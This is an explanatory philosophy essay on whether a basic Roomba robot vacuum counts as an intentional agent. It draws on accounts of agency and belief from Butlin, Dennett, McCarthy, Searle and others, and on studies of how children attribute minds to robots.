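Imagine a robot vacuum that gets a reward of 1 for each gram of dirt. It starts in a hallway, where it can either clean up 1 gram or go through a door into a room with 10 grams. Cleaning either place ends the run. Going through the door earns no reward in itself. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and the program changes each estimate by half the error. The first time the robot goes through the door, the estimate for doing so stays at 0, but the estimate for cleaning the room rises to 5. The second time, the error for going through the door is

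0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5

so that estimate rises to 2.25. This is already more than the 1 gram available in the hallway. The robot will now prefer the door because of the dirt behind it.

This imaginary robot would have a goal on Butlin's account, but hand-programmed machines generally don't. A thermostat responds to temperature without having learned to. A robot programmed to get through a particular maze makes each turn so that it can make the next ones, but it hasn't learned to do this either. Even a program that works out the best plan isn't an agent if its programmer supplied all its information about how the environment works.

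The basic Roomba belongs with these machines. It keeps a running average of the distance between bumps, but this isn't the kind of learning Butlin has in mind, because a low average makes the robot follow edges even if following edges has never got it out of a confined space.

Butlin also distinguishes goals from functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, and it can do this badly, but it isn't an agent. This suggests a good compromise in the dispute about the Roomba: cleaning floors is its function but not its goal. Anyone who thinks, like Millikan, that artifacts can get their functions from their makers' intentions can then say that the robot did its job badly without saying that it wanted to do it well.

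One difficulty for Butlin's account is that it makes agency depend on a system's history. Suppose engineers trained another vacuum to copy the imaginary robot by giving it the correct action for every situation. It would go through the same door at the same time, but it wouldn't be an agent, because the consequences of its actions played no part in its training. Butlin accepts this, and also says that more argument is needed to justify requiring learning at all. Dennett had asked Dretske why evolution or design couldn't play the same role as learning, and whether the Roomba counts as an agent depends on the answer.

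### Simpler kinds of agent

Even if the imaginary robot is an agent, it doesn't obviously understand what dirt is. Other philosophers think agency requires even less. Wong reports that the primitive actions Burge describes don't necessarily require reason or a mind.

Steward (2009) argues in *Animal Agency* that we can make sense of agency without full-blown beliefs. One piece of evidence is an experiment in which 12-month-old babies watched an animation of a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle. Once the researchers had removed the obstacle, the babies looked for longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, which suggests that they expected it to take an efficient route. Most psychologists think that children don't start attributing beliefs to others until at least halfway through their second year, so the babies seem to recognise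 a goal without attributing any beliefs.

Steward nevertheless suspects that robots are poor candidates for agency. They tend to cope badly with obstacles, so it is hard to tell what they are trying to achieve, and we are inclined to think they have no point of view. The basic Roomba gets around chair legs quite well, but its route is so inefficient that someone watching for a few minutes might not be able to tell it was trying to do anything.

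The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues developed a theory of minimal agency that includes bacteria. Longin (2020) sets out their three conditions in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. An agent has to distinguish itself from its surroundings, actively change how it interacts with them, and do so according to its own norms. A bacterium's norms come from its metabolism, because it has to keep taking in material and energy to survive. It can have the goal of surviving without representing that goal.

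Barandiaran and his colleagues conclude that artificial systems don't yet have even this kind of agency. A Roomba can return to its charger, but it doesn't repair its brushes or replace its worn wheels. A bacterium without food eventually dies and breaks down, while a Roomba with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and work again once someone charges it.

Longin disagrees and thinks that AI systems meet all three conditions. They have to tell themselves apart from their surroundings to interact with them, they use energy to change those surroundings, and their programs give them goals. The last point is the weakest, because Longin also says that an agent must generate its own norms, and a norm programmed by an iRobot engineer doesn't seem to meet this condition. If we drop the condition, the Roomba can be a minimal agent, but so can a thermostat.

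None of these theories contradicts (5), because a bacterium isn't an intentional agent.

### Reasons without concepts

Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, challenges (5) more directly by arguing that animals can act for their own reasons without full conceptual abilities. She imagines a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C, works out that A dominates C, and uses this to get what it wants. The same monkey might be unable to apply this reasoning to trees and work out that tree A has more fruit than tree C, even after finding that A has more than B and B has more than C.

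If understanding requires concepts, this monkey is an intentional agent without understanding, and (5) is false. But the monkey seems to understand its companions fairly well, so the more natural conclusion is that understanding doesn't require full conceptual abilities. In that case, the monkey is not a counterexample to (5).

Unlike the Roomba, the animals Hurley discusses can also change some of their behavior when its results change. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food press it less when pressing stops producing food. But they keep approaching the place where food usually appears, even if approaching it stops the food from coming. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson therefore count pressing the lever as an intentional action, but not approaching the food.

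We could try something similar with a Roomba by sliding a box into its path every time it turned away from an obstacle. A creature that turned in order to get past would eventually try something else. The Roomba might make a larger turn if the bumper stayed pressed, but it would respond to later obstacles exactly as before, even the next day. Its turning is more like the rats' approach behavior than their lever pressing.

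Hurley also requires that an agent be able to make mistakes. A thermostat controls the temperature, but its control alone doesn't determine whether it is aiming at 20 degrees and doing badly or aiming at 18 and doing well. She thinks more complex control, together with a history that gives the system functions, could determine what it is aiming at, though she admits she has no decisive argument. The Roomba's designers gave it functions, so the main thing it lacks may be complex control.

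Kopp and Gärdenfors's *Attention as a Minimal Criterion of Intentionality in Robots* proposed attention as a more specific requirement. Kopp had built R1, a robot arm that picked up toy bricks from a moving conveyor belt by following fixed rules that linked camera images to movements. It often succeeded with a single brick, and it adjusted so smoothly when someone moved the brick that it seemed to have intentions. But when there were two bricks, it switched between them and often picked up neither.

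Kopp and Gärdenfors concluded that R1 lacked attention, which requires the ability to identify relevant objects, select one, point sensors at it and stay focused on it. They compare a cat, which can wait outside a hole for a mouse it can no longer see, with a snake, which strikes a mouse using sight or heat, finds it again by smell and locates its head by touch. The snake follows the scent trail even if the mouse dies right in front of it. They suspect that a second mouse could confuse a snake much as a second brick confused R1, but they had no evidence for this.

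The basic Roomba can't pick out objects, so on this proposal it isn't an intentional system. It may seem to stay focused on a wall while following it, but if a suitcase is against the wall, the robot follows the edge of the suitcase and then the wall again as if they were one thing. A robot with attention would need to represent an object as the same thing while the robot's sensor readings changed. This is close to what Burge requires for perception, so the proposal makes intentional agency easier to achieve but doesn't completely separate it from understanding.

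### How much of an agent is a Roomba?

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes agency along five dimensions instead of drawing a single line between agents and everything else. A system can score high on some dimensions and low on others. Dung doesn't score a robot vacuum, but his descriptions make it fairly easy to do so.

| Dimension | What it requires | The basic Roomba |
|---|---|---|
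| Goal-directedness | At least, seeking or maintaining certain states in many situations; at a high level, choosing actions by the expected value of their results | Minimal: it removes dirt it detects and stays off stairs, but doesn't compare results |
| Autonomy | At least, starting its own behaviour; at a high level, relying on what it has learned | Minimal: someone presses a button, then it runs by itself, but it learns almost nothing |
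| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help | Fairly high: it cleans the floor itself, until it gets stuck or its bin is full |
| Planning | Having learned to do one thing for the sake of another | None |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons | None |

The Roomba's scores are similar to those of a bacterium, since Dung thinks all living things have at least a little of the first three. The Roomba also scores higher on efficacy than a text-only language model, although the language model can do many things that seem to require more intelligence. This is one reason Dung treats agency and intelligence as different things.

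Premise (5) applies most clearly to the last row. Dung treats having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons as enough for intentional agency, but he leaves open whether a system without these sophisticated abilities could also be an intentional agent. The first three rows don't require the robot to understand anything, so its scores there are compatible with both (5) and (6).

The rest of the table depends on the first row, because Dung says that a system with no goals isn't an agent. A robot that moved entirely at random would have no goals. Many of the Roomba's turns are random, but its responses to dirt and stairs aren't. For Dung, though, a system has a goal only if attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. He thinks that a pocket calculator fails this test, because saying that it wants to get the right answer adds nothing to saying that it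 calculates. If saying that a Roomba wants to remove dirt adds just as little, the Roomba isn't even a minimal agent.

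## Does it have beliefs if describing it that way predicts what it does?

Dung's condition for having goals resembles older accounts of belief, on which a machine has beliefs if people can predict its behavior well enough by describing it as having them. They don't first have to find out whether its categories are syntactic, feature-based or semantic. Someone who holds this view can accept everything the engineers say about the Roomba, and even agree that it understands nothing, but still deny that this settles whether it is an intentional agent.

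### A thermostat with three beliefs

McCarthy defended a view of this kind in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heating is on. Searle once asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, and McCarthy named the same three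 beliefs. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle says he admires McCarthy's courage.

To compare ways of ascribing beliefs, McCarthy writes *B*(*s*, *p*) for "the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*". Under a good *B*, the machine's beliefs are fairly consistent and change in a reasonable way as new information comes in, and its behaviour looks like a sensible way of pursuing its goals. If two versions of *B* explain the behaviour equally well, but one ascribes all the beliefs of the other and some extra ones, the smaller set is better, a rule that stops people from ascribing beliefs to stones.

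Suppose we say that when the Roomba hits a chair leg, it believes that its way is blocked and that a chair leg is blocking it. The second belief doesn't help explain the turn, because the robot would also turn at a wall, so McCarthy's rule excludes it. We could instead say that the Roomba believes its bumper is pressed. This is as economical as saying it believes its way is blocked, but it makes less sense of the turn. A robot whose goal is to keep moving would also need to believe that a pressed bumper means an obstacle before it had a reason to turn.

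McCarthy adds that the thermostat can believe the room is too cold without understanding the concept of "too cold", because "the room is too cold" is a sentence in our language, not the thermostat's. If he is right, premise (5), that intentional agency requires understanding, loses much of its support. The premise seemed plausible because people assumed that a believer must grasp the content of its beliefs.

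An engineer with a complete listing of a program could in principle work out everything it will do without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy replies that people usually can't observe a program's exact state, and that simulating it may take far too long. Asking what a machine wrongly believes can also make faults easier to find. When it got too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A stuck valve had prevented a controller from turning off the hot water.

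An owner can diagnose a Roomba's faults in the same way. If it keeps turning in the middle of an empty floor, the owner might say it thinks something is in front of it, then check the bumper and find grit in it.

### Searle's answer

Searle argues that, taken literally, McCarthy's claim means that a thermostat, "the hunk of metal on the wall", has beliefs in exactly the same sense as our spouses and children do. He thinks a thermostat isn't even a candidate for real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. He also argues that the claim would defeat AI's claim to be a science of the mind, because such a science must explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers. He says this difference must be in the systems themselves, since otherwise anyone could treat hurricanes as having minds and people as having none.

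McCarthy answers in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* that he never meant that all machines have beliefs, and he excludes telephones, light switches and calculators. He thinks ascribing beliefs is useful only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system, which is sometimes true of thermostats. For example, an adult can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. McCarthy compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which belong in a number system even though we wouldn't need the system if no set had more than one member.

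Searle admits that he gives no argument for his claim that thermostats have no beliefs. His point about anxious and superstitious beliefs is also weaker than it looks, because McCarthy ascribes mental qualities one at a time and doesn't accept that a machine must have one to have another. The candle example even shows how a thermostat could be wrong.

Searle's demand that the difference be in the systems themselves is harder to meet. If a thermostat has beliefs only when this is the best way to express what someone knows, it seems to have them for the child but not for the engineer who built it. McCarthy could reply that the description is equally legitimate for everyone and just more useful to some people. But then he can't exclude the light switch just because nobody needs to describe it that way.

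### Three ways to predict a trip to the dock

Dennett had already made prediction central to his account of belief. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what a system will do. His main example is a chess computer, but a Roomba returning to its dock illustrates them too. Suppose the dock sends out two infrared beams that overlap in front of it. When the battery voltage falls below a certain level, the program makes the robot search for the beams and drive along the overlap.

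A person taking the physical stance predicts the trip from the robot's physical state and the laws of nature. They would need to know the battery's chemistry, the current in the motors, the friction of the carpet and much else. Predicting the whole trip this way would be impractically slow, but the method works well for breakdowns. Someone who sees hair wound tightly around an axle can predict that the wheel will jam.

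The design stance ignores what the parts are made of and assumes that each does its job. An engineer who knows the program can predict that when the battery voltage gets low enough, the robot will find the overlap between the dock's infrared beams and follow it to the dock. This prediction fails if an infrared sensor is broken.

A person who takes the intentional stance treats the robot as a rational agent. They assume that it wants to recharge and believes the dock is by the sofa, so they predict that it will go to the sofa. They can do this without knowing about infrared beams. But the prediction can fail even when every part works, because the robot may be poorly designed. If someone shuts the dock in another room, for example, a rational agent might wait by the door, but the robot may wander around until its battery runs out.

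Dennett says that people can switch between stances without contradicting themselves. In his example, a person takes the intentional stance to play chess against a computer, the design stance to redesign it and the physical stance to repair it. The best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so a human opponent could best predict the computer's move by working out which move was most rational.

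In this early paper, Dennett doesn't claim that such computers really have beliefs. He says the prediction is the same whether one talks about a computer's beliefs or its "information-store". A Roomba could therefore be an intentional system in his sense without being an intentional agent, which acts because of its own beliefs and desires. Ten years later, in "True Believers", Dennett went further and argued that it is a mistake to look for an extra ingredient that separates real believers from systems that are merely handy to treat as believers.

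### The cooperative light switch

If useful prediction is the only test for belief, a description of something as having beliefs must do more than fit its behavior. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham showed why with an example discussed in *Agents as Intentional Systems*. We can describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current whenever it likes, but does so only when it believes we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it.

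The description is coherent and fits everything the switch does. According to *Agents as Intentional Systems*, other researchers have shown that very simple automata can also be described consistently in this way. So being able to describe a Roomba as having beliefs proves nothing, just as being able to fit a utility function to a brick proves nothing. It also proves nothing that many people find such descriptions natural, a tendency psychologists have studied in experiments.

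Shoham answers that describing the switch as an agent "does not buy us anything", because we understand it well enough to have a simpler description. *Agents as Intentional Systems* makes this a general test by defining an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. The stance has to predict something the design stance misses, or make the same predictions with less effort. It can save effort even when a full technical description exists. For example, few people would use a computer's circuit diagrams to explain why a menu appears when they click on an icon.

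By this test, saying that a Roomba wants to recharge is useful to an owner who has never read about its program, because it helps the owner predict what the robot will do. It is less useful to an engineer, because the rule about battery voltage and the dock's beams is short and also predicts what the Roomba does when the door is closed.

Horn, Hallin and colleagues (2013), in *Intentional State-Ascription in Multi-Agent Systems*, claim that even engineers can predict what some of their own robots will do by describing them as having beliefs. They studied a fleet of underwater vehicles at the University of Idaho that search together for possible mines. The vehicles exchange 13-bit messages about their roles and current tasks, and can request permission to send longer ones, such as the location of a suspicious object. A vehicle can also work out what a missing message probably contained and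 compare possible responses to a low battery.

Horn and colleagues argue that the physical stance is useless for predicting the vehicles' behaviour, and that the design stance amounts to the intentional stance because the engineers designed the vehicles as agents with beliefs and goals. The first point is convincing, but the second depends too much on how the engineers thought. An identical fleet built by a team that never mentioned beliefs would be no harder to predict. Better evidence for the intentional stance is that the vehicles, unlike the basic Roomba, keep track of what other vehicles may know and consider situations that haven't happened.

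Dennett thinks that scientists should move from the intentional stance to the design stance when they can. Anyone who calls a state a signal or a command assumes that something can understand it. They can remove that assumption by finding a mechanism that does the job without understanding anything. The Roomba's engineers can do this completely. The bumper "tells" the program about an obstacle by changing a bit, and the program "decides" to turn by following a rule.

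### Does it want to clean the floor?

"It wants to clean the floor" leads to more predictions than "it wants to recharge". The table compares some of these predictions with what a basic Roomba does.

| Situation | What a robot that wanted to clean the floor would do | What the basic Roomba does |
|---|---|---|
| A chair is in the way | Get past it | Usually gets past, after some random turns |
| Someone scatters sand under it | Stay until the sand is gone | Keeps cleaning the spot |
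| Someone spills sand in a corner it has already cleaned | Go back | Returns only by chance |
| It got stuck in a gap yesterday | Avoid the gap | Gets stuck again |
| Someone lifts it into the air | Stop, and start again on the floor | Shuts down if the wheel-drop switch works, but otherwise keeps turning its wheels |

The description works for the first two cases and fails for the next two. Whether it works in the last case depends on one switch. If the switch works, the robot seems to have realised that it is no longer on the floor, but if the switch sticks, the robot continues its cleaning routine in mid-air.

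These failures don't necessarily refute the description. Dennett points out that when a person does something unexpected, we first suppose that they didn't see or hear something, or that they care about something else more, before we conclude that they are irrational. Similarly, we could say that the Roomba doesn't go back to the corner because it doesn't believe there is sand there. This revision is reasonable, and it predicts something new. Shining a bright light on the sand should make no difference, but the robot should start cleaning more thoroughly once it drives over a few grains.

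The revision is stranger for the lifted robot with the broken switch. We would have to say that it believes it is on the floor and would keep believing this if someone tilted it, carried it upstairs or held it out of a window. Saying that it has this belief then amounts only to saying that the switch hasn't changed state.

After enough revisions, the Roomba believes only that its way is blocked or clear, that there is dirt under it, that there is a drop ahead, and a few similar things. Each belief corresponds to a sensor, and each desire to a rule in the program. Dennett describes the same process for agents in general. As people discover more of a system's imperfections, predicting its behavior from beliefs and desires becomes more cumbersome, until they stop assuming that it is rational and use the design stance instead. So the failures don't show that the Roomba has no beliefs, but the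 description that remains hardly differs from the engineers' account.

Dennett says that if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict where it will go without knowing anything about its training. If we then learn that the mouse has just eaten, or that something is blocking its view of the cat, we can change the prediction. Predicting from beliefs and desires saves a lot of effort because each belief can be paired with each desire. Someone who keeps track of ten beliefs and five desires has only 15 things to remember but can pair them in 50 ways.

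The Roomba's supposed beliefs hardly combine. The closest example is its response to a bump, which ends a spiral but can make the robot line up with a new obstacle if it is following a wall. An engineer can list these cases in a few lines, so saying "it believes its way is blocked" does little to shorten the description.

### Are beliefs real patterns?

A description that saves effort might still be only a convenience. New Savanna (2015) explains that Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which don't exist as separate physical things. A Roomba that rolls too far over the top step will tip when its centre of gravity passes the edge. Nobody could find this point by taking the robot apart, but it isn't a fiction, because anyone who gets its location wrong will also be wrong about when the robot tips.

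*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) develops this middle position. A pattern is real if someone can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail, even if the description has some exceptions. One of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three are. All other cells are off at the next step.

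One arrangement of five "on" cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. If nothing gets in its way, it will move 100 squares diagonally in 400 steps. The cells themselves don't move, and the rules contain nothing about gliders. But someone who knows about gliders can predict the glider's position without calculating the state of every cell 400 times.

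We can look for a pattern in the Roomba's trips in the same way. Suppose it gets back to its dock on 96 out of 100 runs. Listing the results takes 100 bits, one for each run. We could instead say "it gets back, except on these four runs". Seven bits can pick out any one of 100 runs, so the exceptions take 28 bits, and this description is shorter than the list if stating the rule takes fewer than 72. If the robot failed on half the runs, the exceptions alone would take 350 bits, more than the full list.

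So the Roomba's return to its dock can be a real pattern. But we don't need a belief and a desire to describe it, because the rule "it returns when its battery is low" is just as short. To show that beliefs are real patterns too, someone would have to find behaviour that can be described more briefly in terms of beliefs than by any such rule. There are many examples in the mouse's behaviour and very few in the Roomba's.

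Dennett's theory helps with Searle's worry that beliefs might depend on who is looking. In "True Believers", Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. If having beliefs depended on an observer needing to ascribe them, people would have none as far as the Martians were concerned. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. For example, they could calculate every movement of a woman walking to a shop for milk without seeing that she would have taken another street if the first had been closed.

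This also gives a better reason to deny that the light switch has beliefs. "Up is on, down is off" is already about as short as a description of the switch can get, whoever uses it. Our knowing how the switch works can't be the reason, because the Martians know how we work. The basic Roomba is closer to the switch than to the woman, because its full program is longer than a sentence but far shorter than a physical description of a brain.

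Still, two sets of beliefs might predict a system's behaviour equally well. According to New Savanna, Dennett holds that no deeper fact would then settle which set was right, though he thinks such cases are very unlikely. McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs to solving a coded message, where people almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short. The Roomba's behaviour is like a very short message. We can say that it wants to keep moving and believes its way is blocked, or that it dislikes being touched and believes something is touching it. Both descriptions predict that it will turn. Fewer descriptions fit a more complex system, such as Dennett's improved thermostat.

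### Similar trips by different machines

Critics object that the intentional stance ignores differences inside a system that matter when conditions change. Three robots might start from the same place in a living room and return to the same dock, the first by following infrared beams, the second by using a stored map, and the third by repeating a recorded series of wheel turns. As long as nothing changes, the description "it wants to recharge and knows where the dock is" predicts the behavior of all three equally well.

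| Change | Follows beams | Uses a map | Repeats recorded turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches the dock | Reaches the dock | Reaches the dock |
| Someone moves the dock to another spot in view | Reaches the dock | Goes to the old spot | Goes to the old spot |
| The beams stop working | Wanders around | Reaches the dock | Reaches the dock |
| Someone puts a chair in the way | Gets around it and finds the beams again | Plans another route | Hits it and goes off course |

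A person who had watched only the ordinary trips couldn't predict these differences. Dennett accepts part of the objection, since he says a successful intentional prediction doesn't confirm any particular theory of how the system works inside. A steel ball that someone steers across a table with a hidden magnet might also seem to want to reach a hole, but we would attribute the goal to the person holding the magnet.

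One reply is that the test should include the changed conditions. Dennett describes a mouse that has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose. If someone moves the bar an inch further away, nobody expects the mouse to take four steps and poke its nose into empty air. The robot that repeats recorded turns does make that kind of mistake, so over a wide enough range of conditions, the intentional stance predicts its behavior badly. Someone using the stance can also distinguish the other two robots by attributing different beliefs to them: the robot with the map believes that the dock is where it used to be, while the one that follows beams has no belief about where the dock is until it detects them.

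But nobody can test every condition, and past success doesn't by itself show that a description will work in new ones. For living things, Dennett relies on natural selection, which gives some reason to expect that a creature will respond sensibly to common events in its environment. For a robot, the best reason usually comes from knowing how it works. An engineer who knows that a robot follows beams can predict what it will do when they fail. A defender of the stance can agree that how a machine works inside is evidence about its beliefs, but maintain that having beliefs still consists in being predictable in a certain way.

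McCarthy is less open to the objection because he ascribes beliefs to a machine's internal states. He rejects definitions based on behaviour alone, since one mental quality can stop another from showing. A person might think someone is thick-headed, for example, but be too polite to say so. McCarthy would say that a thermostat still knows the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because describing it that way could help a person repair the system. By the same reasoning, a Roomba with disconnected motors could still believe that its way is blocked, although it would no longer turn.

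Allen suggests that researchers compare animals, people and machines to find out where ascribing states such as belief is useful, rather than starting with a definition. He compares this to how people came to understand gold. They first identified it by its colour, density and hardness, and had to study many samples before they could explain what those samples had in common. Predictive success might be a similar starting point for beliefs. Researchers could collect systems whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well, see whether they work alike inside, and then ask whether a robot that follows beams to its dock belongs with them.

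## Why do people describe robot vacuums as having minds?

An engineer can describe a basic Roomba briefly and accurately without mentioning beliefs or desires, yet someone who watches it bump around under a table may still say that it wants to get out. If people say this because they have noticed something the engineer's description leaves out, that is evidence against (6), the conclusion that the robot is not an intentional agent. It is much weaker evidence if they would say the same about something that obviously has no mind.

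### What makes a machine seem to have a mind?

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animated film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. They asked 34 viewers to write down what they had seen. According to *The Thought Experiments are Rigged* (Adleberg, 2013), all but one freely described the shapes as agents. The other viewer described the film in geometric terms, but she also once called a triangle "he". People don't usually see agents in shapes that move in a straight line at a constant speed.

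Adleberg draws on a theory that people readily treat something as an agent if it has eyes, moves, or behaves in ways that have no obvious physical cause. A Roomba has no eyes, but it moves without anyone pushing it and turns when it reaches furniture. Its program sets the angle of many turns at random, so an onlooker can't see why it went one way rather than another, which may make it seem even more like an agent.

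Real machines have similar effects. In a study by Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir, *The minds of machines* (2023), 5- and 7-year-olds ascribed more emotions and physical experiences to a robot dog that moved by itself than to one that a person controlled remotely. Datteri describes another study, in which people chose among Dennett's three stances towards a motorised wheelchair. They favoured the intentional stance more when the wheelchair reacted to things than when it repeated a fixed pattern.

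People also have a practical reason to talk this way. *Extraordinary entities* (Weisman, 2022) reviews research showing that almost everyone except very young children regards robots as machines that aren't alive, but that people of all ages are comfortable treating them as agents that plan and remember. Weisman suggests that working out what affects a robot's behaviour is often more urgent than deciding what kind of thing it is. Someone whose Roomba is heading for a glass of water on the floor needs to know what it will do next, and can move the glass without deciding whether the robot is more like an animal or a toaster.

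### What 127 children said about a Roomba

Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 about a Roomba, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and Nao, a 58-centimetre robot with a face, arms and legs. The researchers met most of the children at a museum or in their laboratory in the north-eastern United States. About two thirds of the children already knew of the Roomba, but only about one in ten knew of Nao.

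The children watched a video of each machine, up to 20 seconds long. In its video, the Roomba moved around a bedroom carpet and turned at walls and furniture. An experimenter then asked whether the machine could think, choose to move, know good from bad, have feelings, get scared, feel pain or get hungry, among other things. A "no" scored 0, and a child who said "yes" then chose between "a little bit" (1), "a medium amount" (2) and "a lot" (3). The experimenter also asked whether it was okay to hit the machine or yell at it, and stronger disapproval scored higher.

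Flanagan and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions that people tend to answer similarly. They found three groups, which they called Experience, Mind and Moral Treatment. The table gives the average scores and the children's answers to a separate question about whether each machine was more like a computer (0) or a person (5).

| What the children judged | Roomba | Alexa | Nao |
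|---|---|---|---|
| Experience, such as pain, hunger and fear (0 to 3) | 0.35 | Not reliably different from the Roomba | 0.83 |
| Mind, such as thinking and knowing good from bad (0 to 3) | 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Moral treatment (0 to 3) | 1.84 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| More like a computer or a person (0 to 5) | 0.95 | 1.07 | 2.08 |

The Roomba scored lowest for Mind, and about the same as Alexa for Experience. The Mind scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the Roomba's score averages only the questions about thinking and knowing good from bad, while Nao's also includes the questions about having feelings and choosing to move. For the Roomba, choosing to move was grouped with the questions about pain and fear. Perhaps the children thought of its movement as something like an animal's, and didn't connect it with thinking.

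Older children ascribed fewer thoughts and feelings to all three machines. The Mind score fell by 0.16 points with each year of age, an estimated difference of about 1.1 points between a 4-year-old and an 11-year-old. Experience scores fell by roughly 0.2 points a year, and fastest for Nao. Age made no clear difference to whether children considered a machine more like a computer or a person. Even the younger children, who ascribed the most thoughts and feelings to the Roomba, generally considered it more like a computer.

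The scores for moral treatment hardly differed between the machines. But a child can think it is wrong to hit a Roomba without thinking it has a mind. One 10-year-old said yelling at a machine might break its microphone, while another said the robot would feel sad. Adults can also object to mistreating a robot for reasons that don't depend on it having a mind. In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) hold that a Roomba has no more moral rights than an old-fashioned push vacuum cleaner, but that it would still be wrong to kick one in anger in front of a child because of how it might affect the child.

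### Could the Roomba have done otherwise?

Flanagan and colleagues also told the children that someone had programmed the Roomba to clean only the bedroom, and that it was now doing so. About 72% said it was doing this on purpose, and 57% said it could choose to do something else. When the Roomba ran over someone's toe and hurt it, only 3% said it did so on purpose, but 74% said it could have chosen not to.

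Across the three machines, each extra year of age lowered the odds that a child would say a machine could go against its programming by 37%. If 80% of one age group said so, we would expect about 72% of children a year older to say the same. A 7-year-old explained that the Roomba couldn't choose to move because "basically it has to move no matter what".

The odds of saying that a machine followed its programming "on purpose" rose by 61% with each year of age. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children might mean "by design" rather than "because it wanted to", so that the Roomba cleans the bedroom on purpose because somebody made it to do that. If so, older children might be describing the robot's function in words that sound like they refer to its intentions.

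The interviews are also limited because most of the children were white and had a parent or other main caregiver with a college degree. Flanagan and colleagues admit that a young child's "yes" to a yes-or-no question doesn't always show what the child believes.

### Four questions about a robot's mind

Even a sincere answer can be hard to interpret. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, argue that researchers often confuse four questions:

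- Do robots have minds?
- Do people believe that robots have minds?
- Which mental states do people ascribe to robots?
- Does ascribing mental states to robots help people predict what they will do?

According to Thellman and Ziemke, a person may describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then deny that it has a mind when someone asks directly. They point out that people who watch Donald Duck angrily chasing two chipmunks ascribe anger to him while knowing he is a drawing. In the same way, an owner who says the Roomba is annoyed with the rug may not believe it has any feelings.

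The way researchers ask also affects the answers. In one study, people could say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it "identified" the location, and they preferred "identified". If the researchers had offered only "knew", they might have concluded that people believed the robot had knowledge.

Researchers also disagree about which mental states people ascribe to robots. One study found that people credit robots with memory and planning but not with fear or pleasure. Another found that people accept that a robot could see red, which is also an experience, but not that it could feel pain or anger. The children's low Experience score for the Roomba fits either finding, because most of the Experience questions were about emotions or unpleasant states such as pain and hunger.

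McLaughlin and Rose asked people about hypothetical robots made of silicon and steel that would behave exactly like familiar living beings. People mostly denied that these robots would have the sensations they attributed to the living beings. If people don't think even these robots have sensations, someone who says a Roomba is annoyed is probably not stating a considered belief about its feelings.

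The question about prediction needs a different kind of study. Thellman and Ziemke recommend the false-belief task, which psychologists developed to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. A child watches someone see where an object is and then leave. The object is then moved, and the child has to predict where the person will look for it. The right answer is the old place, so a child who considers only where the object really is will get it wrong.

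An experimenter could adapt the false-belief test for robot vacuums by moving the dock while the robot is in another room. People who think the robot still believes the dock is in its old place will predict that it goes there. That prediction would be right for a robot that uses a map, but not for one that follows the dock's beams. The test would therefore measure whether ascribing a belief to a particular robot helps people predict its behavior, rather than whether they find it natural to ascribe one.

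Thellman and Ziemke separate the question of why people describe robots as having minds from the question of whether robots really have them. Dennett's later theory of belief connects the two, but on that theory, whether a robot has beliefs depends on how accurately people can predict its behavior by attributing beliefs to it, not on how many people make such predictions.

### Wanting without being rational

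People can ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot without expecting it to act rationally on them. Datteri argues that research on robots has mostly neglected this point, even though Dennett's intentional stance includes an assumption that the system is rational.

Suppose two people watch a robot vacuum with a low battery. Both say that it wants to recharge and believes its dock is in the kitchen. One assumes it will do whatever is most rational given that desire and belief. The other assumes only that it follows a rule: if it wants to recharge and believes the dock is in a certain room, it turns towards that room. Both predict that it will head for the kitchen. But if a bin is blocking the dock, the first person might expect the robot to look for a way around it, while the second might expect it to keep driving into the bin.

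The second person uses mental words but thinks of the robot as a mechanism. Datteri thinks it reasonable to expect ordinary people to think this way, though he says researchers still have to find out whether they do. This would explain how someone can say that a Roomba wants to get out from under the sofa and, without sensing a contradiction, expect it to get stuck there again tomorrow.

People can also assume that a system is rational without ascribing a mind to it. Datteri discusses the psychologist John Anderson's method of predicting behaviour by working out what the best action for a system would be, given its goals, its surroundings and its limited ability to process information. We can say that a thermostat's goal is to keep a room within a certain temperature range without saying that it desires this.

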